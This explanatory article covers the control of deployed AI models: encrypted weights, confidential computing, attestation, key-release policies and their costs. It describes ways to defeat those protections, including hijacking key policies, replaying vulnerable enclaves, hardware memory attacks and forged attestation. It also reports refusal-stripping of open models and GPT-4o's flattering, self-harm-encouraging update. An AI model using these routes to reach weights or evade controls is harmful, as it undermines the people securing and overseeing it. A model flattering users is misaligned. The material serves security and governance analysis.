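# Who controls access to deployed AI models: encryption, confidential computing and hardware-bound serving

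## What it takes to query a deployed model, and who can refuse

Access control for AI models is the legal, commercial and technical means by which organisations decide who gets an answer from a model, and on what terms. A deployed model has been put into service so that people or programs can send it requests. The company that owns a model may run it on another firm's machines, for customers who have their own systems and rules. Most people don't see these separate organisations because they use the model through a website or an app. Each organisation may be able to refuse a request or read it, and encryption and specialised hardware can move those abilities from one organisation to another.

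### What an answer requires

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of open models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

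Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of matrix multiplications, and converts the result back into text. The software computes on the actual values, so it needs full access to the weights, the input and the output, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress. On an ordinary machine, anyone who can inspect the memory during inference can read all three.

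A model can answer a query only if somebody holds its weights in readable form. Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security measures from the American research organisation RAND, therefore lists replication of the model among the results of theft.

The weights are of little use without suitable hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory for the weights alone. Providers run such models on accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs), and may spread one model over many of them. Hardware is therefore a serious obstacle to running models this large, but only a slight one for some smaller models, which need far less memory.

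The last condition is an interface that accepts the request, usually an application programming interface (API), through which a program submits an input and receives the output. The service behind it can check the account and filter the input before it reaches the model. Anyone who has the weights and the machines can write their own interface, so this condition restricts only people who depend on someone else for the weights or machines.

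Refusing a query at the interface is different from training a model to decline harmful requests. A model that declines has still run, and anyone who holds its weights can retrain it to stop declining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already retrained thousands of downloadable text models for this purpose.

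### Who takes part

Three parties have a direct role in a query. The model provider owns the weights and offers the model for use. The operator runs the machines, and may be a cloud company, a customer or the provider itself. The data owner is the user or organisation whose queries and answers the model processes. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, a hospital that installs a model in its own server room is both operator and data owner.

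Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for the case in which the provider, the data owner and the operator do not trust one another. The provider wants to hide the weights from the other two, and the data owner wants to hide its prompts and the answers from the other two. The operator wants to assure both that it cannot see the weights, prompts or answers.

Other parties are less directly involved. The chip maker takes no part in individual queries, but in some of the arrangements below its chips are used to verify the machine they sit in, and everyone else has to rely on them. An auditor is an outsider who checks which model is running or how it behaves, and normally sees only what the other parties agree to show or are legally required to show.

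The state can give orders to any party within its reach. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud company, AWS, to revoke all users' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Anthropic cited a US government export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

### Keys, hashes and signatures

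Encryption uses a key to scramble data. Under the definition used by the US standards institute NIST, only someone who knows the key can reproduce or reverse the operation. Whoever controls the key, which is very short, therefore controls the encrypted file, even if the file is a terabyte.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. If anyone changes a single weight in a model file, the hash no longer matches. A digital signature combines a hash with a secret key, so that others can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. A signature does not hide the data. NIST's *digital signature* entry lists authenticity and integrity among its protections but expressly excludes confidentiality.

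The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines three states of data: data in storage is at rest, data crossing a network is in transit, and data being processed is in use. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine, and RAND recommends both for model weights. Data is still exposed during processing. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warns on its *confidential computing* page that outsiders may read or alter data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

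Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area whose memory the machine's own operator should be unable to read or alter. "Attested" means that the hardware signs a statement about what is running there, which a key-release service can check before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The chip still works on unencrypted values inside the TEE. Other methods compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that these were not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

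### Three powers that come apart

"Control of a model" can mean being able to read its weights, decide who may query it, or read what people ask it. One company often holds all three powers, so they are easily mistaken for one.

OpenAI still has the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but it published them for anyone to download, so it cannot choose who queries the copies on other people's machines or see those queries. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

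With the June 2026 directive, the government stopped every AWS customer from using two models. It controlled who could query them without needing a copy of the weights or seeing any prompts.

A customer can also control the readable logs of its queries without controlling the model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which Anthropic's automated systems scan a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer. One participating company says that it keeps the logs in its own environment under its own keys. This gives it neither a copy of the weights nor a say over who else may use the model. Anthropic's software still examines the traffic, even when no employee needs to. The description comes from Anthropic and a satisfied customer, so it is better evidence of how the scheme is designed than of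 how well it works.

Anyone who can read and copy the weights, and can find the hardware to run them, also gains the other two powers over their own copy, because they can decide who uses it and log everything. But a company can read millions of queries or turn away millions of users without gaining any access to the weights.

### Four ways of offering a model

The table compares the most common ways of offering a model, along with one that confidential computing makes possible, in which the weights sit sealed on the customer's machine. It leaves out the state, which can intervene in any of these arrangements through the parties listed.

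| Arrangement | Who can copy the model | Who can refuse a query | Who can read a query | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | Provider | Provider | Data owner; provider | Provider |
| Cloud-hosted model | Provider; the cloud company holds a working copy | Cloud company, under its own rules and the provider's conditions | Data owner; cloud company | Cloud company, by its own decision or at the provider's request |
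| Sealed weights on the customer's machine | Provider alone, while the seal holds | Customer; the provider can withhold the key | Customer | Customer, by switching off; provider, by withholding the key at the next start |
| Openly published weights | Anyone | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy | Whoever runs a copy, and its users | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy; nobody for all copies |

A provider that serves a model through its own API on its own machines has all three powers. If it rents the machines, the cloud company may gain some of the powers listed for it in the second row. The provider can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b,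 which OpenAI could stop distributing, though it could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

The provider's policy determines what it does with the queries it can read. Under a rule for its most capable models, Anthropic promises to delete prompts and answers after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Anthropic relaxed the rule after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Customers cannot directly check that a deletion has taken place.

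Cloud hosting divides control between the host and the model's provider. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many providers, copies each provider's software into accounts that only the Bedrock team can enter. The provider therefore has no access to customers' prompts, the answers or the logs, according to AWS's *Data protection* page. But the provider can still set terms, and Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2. For these models, according to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself. If a customer's account forbids retention, Bedrock blocks requests to these models unless the customer has obtained an exemption.

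The terms for Fable 5 have already changed once. InfoQ reported that at launch, customers had to accept a setting that sent their data to Anthropic for possible review by its staff. AWS now describes that setting as legacy and states that it shares no content with model providers. Within months, the right to read queries had passed from Anthropic to AWS, while the weights stayed where they were and Anthropic still set the conditions of use. This clearly shows that the power to read queries is separate from control over the weights or the conditions of use.

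Sealing the weights goes further, because it also prevents the operator from seeing the model. In a design published by the chip maker NVIDIA, the model arrives at the customer's site encrypted and is decrypted only inside protected memory, after a key-release service has approved the machine. The customer decides which inputs enter, where the outputs go and what to log, and the provider sees neither inputs nor outputs. In its comparison of the options, NVIDIA, which sells the hardware for this, says that an API protects the provider's property, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. The comparison leaves out misuse, although a provider that cannot see a customer's private inputs also loses its usual means of noticing that somebody is planning an attack with its model.

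After open publication, the provider appears in the table only as one holder among many. Casper and colleagues credit open publication with real benefits, including independent safety research on models close to the frontier, but see its lack of central control as the main difficulty in managing risk. People have long disagreed about how to weigh the benefits against the risks.

### Structured access

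The case for letting people use a model without handing it over goes back to Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), published when laboratories mostly saw a choice between releasing a model and keeping it to themselves. Shevlane proposed treating a model as a tool that people can use without getting a copy, as well as a piece of information that its developer can publish or withhold. The developer would have to limit what people do with the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it, since a user who can alter the system can remove the limits.

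His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI text model. Researchers sent inputs to copies that OpenAI kept, and companies needed OpenAI's approval to build the model into their products. OpenAI prohibited certain uses, such as targeted political advertising. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's shorter account, explained how a developer could enforce such rules by monitoring use and cutting off those who broke them. He also saw this arrangement as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible. A developer that has kept the weights can still restrict what the model may do, or withdraw it.

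OpenAI made these decisions alone, an arrangement Shevlane considered incomplete. He suggested that a neutral third party might decide which uses to permit, and that governments might eventually prohibit some uses and could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study those models. Developers now also decide who can use each model. CX Today reported that Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 generally but restricts Mythos 5.1 to organisations it has vetted.

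The scheme depends on where the model runs. *Structured access* favoured cloud services, in which the developer does not give users the software itself, and considered limits much less promising for a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

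## Encrypted weights that open only on approved hardware

Sealed weights are meant to impose limits when the model runs on the user's own hardware, the case Shevlane found less promising. How well they work depends on what a machine must prove before the key-release service sends the key, and on who sets those conditions.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for running a provider's model in another organisation's data centre, such as a bank's. NVIDIA's design works in much the same way.

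The provider encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a second key, which stays inside the key-release service. The wrapped data key can be sent with the model file because it is useless without the second key. The service never has to handle the model file.

The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it is still worth guarding, because a thief can keep it until somebody leaks the key or breaks the encryption. A cipher is also safe only up to a certain amount of data per key, and the weights of a large model can exceed that limit.

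The bank's staff then start a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the provider builds and signs the image from which the virtual machine starts, and the operator configures the hardware and launches the virtual machine. The virtual machine runs as a TEE, so even the bank's operating system cannot read its memory. During start-up, the hardware hashes the software as it loads, and these hashes make up the measurement. If the bank altered the image so that it copied the weights to a disk, the measurement would change.

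The key has to come from outside the image, after the machine has started, because anyone who has the image can take it apart and find a key hidden inside.

To get the key that decrypts the weights, the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves the protected memory, can decrypt it. The key-release service sends a nonce, a random number used once. The CPU then signs an attestation that includes the measurement, the nonce and the public key, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. According to NVIDIA, each Blackwell GPU has a signing key that the factory fuses into the chip and that no software can read.

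The nonce prevents the bank from reusing an attestation that it recorded before tampering with the machine. The signed statement must also include the public key. Otherwise the bank could forward a genuine attestation from an untouched machine, attach its own public key, and receive the model's key in a form it could decrypt.

The service now checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches its policy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* specifies that the system must "fail closed", so the service withholds the key if any check fails. If every check passes, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. The message travels over the bank's network, but the bank cannot decrypt it. The virtual machine then uses the data key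 to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

NVIDIA runs an attestation service that compares evidence from the CPU and GPU with known good values. A provider that relies on this service depends on NVIDIA each time a sealed model starts. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event. In that case, withholding the key prevents the next start but does not stop a copy that is already running, which is the gap that leases are meant to close.

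The weights still have to get from the CPU to the GPU. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own TEE and an encrypted link to the CPU's TEE. Designers can also attach an accelerator that lacks these features to the CPU's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", since the data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a compromise of this sort for its own servers. Anthropic would again have to trust the companies that run its machines, because it would rely on them for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

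One experiment provides some evidence that the exchange works on real hardware. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service around a public language model and a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. Intel TDX is a feature of Intel's server processors that turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE. The adapter's owner and the client each check the attestation before they send anything. When the researchers modified the application or the start-up settings, the checks failed before either party had released its secret. The researchers chose the modifications themselves and excluded attacks that infer secrets from the chip's timing or other physical behaviour, so the experiment supports the protocol but doesn't test the hardware's own security.

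### How much software to trust

A measurement identifies software but does not show that the software is safe. If the approved program has a hidden function that sends the weights to the program's author, the attestation will still be valid and the key-release service will release the key.

The parties therefore need to inspect the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that this assurance fails if one party controls the build. A provider that builds the program could add code that reveals the bank's prompts, and an operator that builds it could add code that reveals the provider's weights. The two companies prefer a reproducible build, in which every party compiles the same source code and gets an identical file. Each party can then compare its file with the one that will run.

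This is much easier for a small program than a large one. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* places the whole model server inside the TEE, and every other component that can read the weights, prompts or answers. This lets customers use familiar serving software, but somebody has to trust all of it, and each update changes the measurement.

Anthropic prefers a small loader that decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. Most of the inference server stays outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without affecting confidentiality. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has then signed. This arrangement seems better for Anthropic's own machines because it leaves far less code to check. But an outside customer would still have to trust Anthropic's review unless they could read and rebuild the programs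 themselves.

### Whoever edits the policy controls the model

With a key-release service, a thief doesn't need to learn the key and only has to get onto the list of machines or people that the service accepts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service, which differ mainly in who can change that list.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption policy is the provider's account with the cloud company that runs the model, because cloud companies offer key services that can already check attestations. It is also the easiest place to subvert. In the paper's example, an attacker takes over the provider's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy to gain permission to decrypt them, without having to break the encryption or attack the TEE. The cloud company could do much the same because it runs the key service, so encrypting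 the weights does little to protect them from that company if the policy stays on its servers.

The second option is a key service on a machine that belongs to the provider, possibly in another cloud. The company that hosts the model then has no access to the policy, but the provider has to build the service, protect its keys, secure the connection over the internet and validate attestations correctly, since a mistake in validation could let an impostor through. An attacker could still edit the policy by breaking into the provider's machine or recruiting one of its administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list both kinds of compromise as risks in their paper, so their claim that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy seems too strong.

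In NVIDIA's flow, the provider uploads its keys and policy to an on-premises key service. If that service runs on the customer's machine and only software guards the policy, the customer has the technical means to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the assurance broken in that case.

The third option puts the key service inside the TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. RAND calls for such keys at its two highest security levels, which it designed for models that state-backed groups might try to steal. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that a TEE encrypts its memory with a temporary key and that operators frequently start and stop machines, so a secret that must survive a restart has to be stored elsewhere. Some virtual-machine TEEs have no suitable storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest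 a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, though they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering.

A policy can also become too lenient without any attack. Li and colleagues wrote a strict policy that accepted only machines with up-to-date security software. The cloud platform they used reported "OutOfDate", so they changed the policy to accept that status for the experiment and kept the other checks. This was reasonable in a laboratory, but a provider will face the same choice whenever an important customer is a few patches behind, and the person who grants the exception determines how strong the protection is.

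Old versions of the TEE software are a related danger. Once somebody finds a flaw in an approved version, the provider must remove that version's measurement from the policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, receive the key because the policy still approves it, and exploit the flaw to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another name for a TEE).

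An administrator who can edit the policy can stop the model from starting anywhere by deleting every approved measurement, without reading any weights or prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, and for especially dangerous models they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a model has to start. These precautions make abuse easier to notice or harder to time, but somebody still controls the policy. Anthropic is exploring having other parties check the trusted code and run their own key servers. A single key can also be divided among several holders.

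### Keeping the provider from its own weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider sealing a model against its own provider. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that a provider may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that its staff can't read them directly and a bribed employee can't copy them.

There are two ways to do this. The provider can train the model on well-defended but ordinary servers, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the readable copy. This is simpler, but the weights are exposed throughout training, and the protection fails if any readable copy survives, such as in a forgotten backup. Alternatively, the provider can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that a readable copy never exists outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such training to others.

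With either method, the provider can still run the model, sell access and refuse customers. It gives up only the ability to read and copy the weights, and even that depends on who can approve new software for the TEE. If the provider's management can approve a program that exports the weights, they are protected from individual employees but not from the company's own later decisions. A firmer commitment would require the provider to get an outside party's consent before changing the software or the policy.

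### A kind of chip, a particular chip or a place

A key-release policy can bind a model to a type of chip. The key service then accepts any attestation that traces back to the manufacturer and shows an approved chip type with approved firmware. The bank can therefore replace a broken GPU without asking the provider. However, anyone else who obtains a copy of the encrypted file and can reach the key service can also open the model on their own machine of the same kind, if it loads the approved software.

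To bind the model to particular devices, the provider has to list them. Each GPU signs with its own key, so the service can accept the eight chips in the bank's server and reject identical chips elsewhere. The provider must update the list after every repair, and a customer whose server fails at night may have to wait for someone at the provider to approve the replacement.

Neither kind of binding ties the model to a location. The evidence that NVIDIA requires covers the CPU, the GPU, the virtual machine's image, its launch settings and the firmware, all of which stay the same if someone moves the server to another country. Enforcing a rule about location therefore requires other evidence, such as an inspection of the building.

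Timing can also help locate a chip, because no signal travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends a challenge and receives the chip's signed reply two milliseconds later, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer while the signing key stays in the chip. The method gives only a maximum distance. Slow networks and signing time increase that distance, which is a serious problem near a border.

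Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that customers are asking AI companies to supply valuable frontier models for infrastructure that the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within a country's legal borders. A genuine certificate from an approved chip shows that the chip is the right kind, but not that it is still in the country.

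### Rules about users have to be written somewhere

Attestation doesn't identify the person who sends a query. Once the bank's machine has passed the check, the model will answer an employee, a contractor or a thief with an employee's password, unless a separate access control blocks them.

NVIDIA's architecture puts an entry layer in front of the sealed machine to authenticate callers and forward approved requests. Attestation and key release are a separate part of the design. If the customer runs the entry layer, the customer decides who can use the model and can change those rules without altering the measurement checked in attestation. The provider's contract may forbid the customer from reselling access, but the encryption doesn't enforce that restriction.

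Hardware can enforce a rule only if the rule is part of the measured software. A prototype by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, and Mithril Security, a start-up, demonstrates this most clearly. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a hypothetical "custodian" who leases a valuable model to a "borrower" but doesn't trust the borrower with the weights. For instance, the United States might lease a model to an ally without giving the ally a copy or seeing the ally's data.

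The prototype uses Intel SGX, a feature that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The protected program starts on the borrower's machine without the model and sends an attestation to the custodian's server. If the server accepts it, the two agree on a key and the custodian sends the model over an encrypted connection.

The custodian also sets a query budget in advance. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains that the protected program checks this budget before every query. When the budget runs out, the program requests more from the custodian, who can agree or refuse. If the custodian shuts down its server, the program approves no further queries.

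The borrower cannot remove the counter, because a program without it would have a different measurement and would never receive the model. The custodian can therefore limit the number of queries without reading them. This limit is crude, because the program counts a request for help with a cyberattack the same way as a request for a medical diagnosis.

The prototype is also a long way from a commercial service. Its public demonstration ran COVIDNet, a medical-imaging model, on an Intel CPU. The Future of Life Institute said the system was not necessarily deployable as it stood, because of the CPU's performance and because specific attacks on the hardware needed countermeasures. Mithril no longer maintains the software it built the prototype on.

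More elaborate rules are possible. Li and colleagues gave the parties to their service separate roles, so that a client can use the private adapter without reading it, and the adapter's owner can supply it without seeing the client's queries. Anthropic has suggested that its trusted loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful content, before it runs a query. A rule about the content of requests would then be as hard to remove as the counter in the prototype. But a rule about who may use the model would still depend on checking a password or another credential, and any TEE will accept a credential from whoever holds it.

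### A common format for the conditions

Each of these designs needs a precise statement of the conditions for releasing the key. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed a common format for these statements, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique argues in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (23 September 2026) that the release conditions should be placed beside the model. He adds that the decision to release the key comes before the first query and must remain valid after later software updates.

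The check resembles the one in the bank example, with a "key broker" as the key-release service. The new part would be an agreed format. A provider could state its conditions once, and customers with different hardware and key services could apply them.

The standard is still a developer preview, and the evidence for it is thin. It has 91 public tests, but as Help Net Security points out, they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests shows that the code follows its own rules, but checking whether a particular server protects a model requires a separate test on that server.

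OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, the generation of GPU before Blackwell, and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That is better evidence than the public tests, though it comes from the company that wrote the standard. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps outsiders confirm that the program they have matches its source code, but the program could still contain mistakes.

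No design in this family can distinguish a valid signature made by an intact chip from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this weakness and cites published research on physical attacks.

### What the protection costs

Providers are unlikely to seal their models if doing so doubles the price of an answer. The most detailed measurements on recent hardware come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). It compares the same work with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also publish unfavorable results.

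The table gives their main results for inference. A token is a word or part of a word, and throughput is the total number of tokens the system produces per second for all its users.

| Model | GPUs | Setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Standard serving software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Modified serving software, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
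| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14.4% |

The range is wide because confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. It slows communication, and some systems communicate far more than others.

Part of the cost comes from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12 microseconds. For each step of generating text, the delay is therefore roughly

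extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

With Qwen3.5-9B on one GPU, the serving software sent about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds and reduced throughput by a third.

Software can remove most of this slowdown by bundling many commands into one. In an artificial test, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long with the commands sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long with all of them in a single bundle.

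The worst losses in the table have a related cause. Normally the GPU works on the next token while the CPU is still collecting the last one. Under confidential computing, the standard software made the GPU wait, and Asad and Grunseid avoided this by moving the collection to a separate process. The first two rows of the table use models of very different sizes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of this change. But Asad and Grunseid report that on a single GPU the change cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without confidential computing.

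Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes the rest of the slowdown, because it reduces the capacity of those connections by roughly 10 to 18 per cent. Better software can't remove this slowdown, but a provider can reduce it by using fewer GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about half as much throughput on four GPUs as on eight, and the four delivered 94 per cent of the eight's output. Most of the traffic that slows the system occurs while the model reads the prompt. Long answers spread that delay over more tokens than short answers do, which is why short answers lost 14.4 per cent of throughput.

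Training involves more traffic between GPUs, and protection slows it more. Asad and Grunseid put the slowdown at 10 to 13 per cent. One of their runs, which used less precise 8-bit numbers to save time, took 24 per cent longer under protection. A provider that trained inside a TEE to keep its own staff from the weights would have to accept this slowdown as well.

NVIDIA advertises that its newer B300 GPU keeps up to 98 per cent of its unprotected performance. In the company's table for Qwen3.5-397B, throughput falls by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompt. These figures come from software that already includes improvements for confidential computing, and they broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's results for well-configured systems.

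Older hardware loses a similar percentage of throughput but offers weaker protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of between 4.4 and 7.5 per cent when running Llama2 7B, a much smaller model, on one H100. The loss is low partly because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct connections to other GPUs.

The same study, which Intel supported and supplied with hardware, also ran Llama2 entirely on Intel CPUs. On a single processor, TDX added 5.5 to 10.7 per cent overhead and SGX added 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. On two processors, the TDX overhead rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, and SGX became impractical, with overheads of up to 230 per cent. For a small model with few simultaneous requests, protected CPUs could still be cheaper than a protected H100, which cost up to twice as much per token. That advantage disappeared as the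 number of requests grew. CPUs are therefore an option for modest private services but not for the largest models.

Li and colleagues report a 0.9 per cent overhead from the additional checks in their service on Intel TDX. Both of the runs they compared took place inside the TEE, so the figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself.

Judging by these measurements, a provider with well-tuned software and fairly long answers will lose a few per cent of its throughput, while one that simply switches the protection on may lose a third. Losing a few per cent is worthwhile to protect a valuable model, but an operator might well leave the protection off to avoid losing a third.

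All of Asad and Grunseid's results come from a single server. Its eight GPUs have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, enough together to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. But large services often divide the work among several servers, and they usually rely on direct transfers between the GPUs and the network to do so. Confidential computing on this hardware blocks those transfers, so the data has to take a slower route through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the whole service.

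They also did not measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take. Loading the weights will take longer, because the protected link from CPU to GPU carried 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. At those speeds, 100 gigabytes of weights take about half a minute to load instead of two seconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it adds up for an operator that starts and stops machines throughout the day to match demand.

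## How well the hardware keeps its secrets

A provider that ships encrypted weights to somebody else's machine relies on an argument with four premises:

- Premise 1: The chip's signing key stays secret, so only a genuine chip can produce a valid attestation.
- Premise 2: Whoever holds the machine can neither read nor alter the memory inside the TEE.
- Premise 3: The measured software does not leak the weights.
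- Premise 4: Nobody subverts the key-release service or its policy.

Only software that the provider has approved can read the weights, so the provider still controls them on a machine it doesn't own.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and they are not independent. For instance, Intel's attestation software runs in its own TEE and keeps a signing key there, so anyone who can read that TEE's protected memory can also steal the key.

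### Reading memory from outside the processor

A server's main memory sits on removable modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts whatever a TEE writes there, and current server chips do this deterministically. With the same key K, the same data m at the same address a always gives the same ciphertext:

c = E(K, a, m)

Someone who watches the traffic cannot read the encrypted data directly, but can see when a value recurs and sometimes work out secrets from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own machines, identifies this as a major root cause of two of the attacks below. Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption at every write. Intel dropped this on servers so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Few useful language models would fit into 512 megabytes, so the change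 made TEEs large enough for AI, but it also weakened their security.

In autumn 2025, two university groups demonstrated inexpensive attacks on protected server memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, which extracts cryptographic keys from memory traffic, according to Underhill (2025) in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which can also alter protected memory. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the cost of the devices at $50 to $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report the American group's later attack on the newer DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. All three attacks require someone to open the server and fit a device between the memory and the board.

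The attack in the last row of the table, from *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), needs no physical access.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Open server; up to $1,000 | Keys that SGX protects, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP (AMD's TEE for virtual machines) with DDR4 | Open server; about $50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; corruption or replay of protected memory |
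| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Open server and control of its operating system; under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Administrator's control of the server, including its firmware | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

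Earlier work had put the price of such memory-tapping equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts, so the cost no longer protects a model worth millions. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a server normally has. It takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

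The start-up checks don't catch these attacks. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM device behaves normally while the machine starts, passes every trust check, and begins its attack later. Chuang and colleagues took the key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's attestation can report. Even the strict policy that Li and colleagues first wrote would have accepted that status.

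### Passing the GPU's checks without a protected GPU

None of the attacks in the table extracted the signing key from an NVIDIA GPU, but Chuang and colleagues still got past GPU attestation. Once they could forge the CPU's attestation, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a front end for a language model that passed NVIDIA's checks with no TEE protecting it.

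A GPU's signature shows that a protected GPU exists, but not that it is in the machine requesting the key. The key-release service relies on the CPU's TEE to establish that link, so a forged CPU attestation breaks it. Even if the GPU's signing key is intact, it gives little protection to a provider whose policy accepts a compromised CPU.

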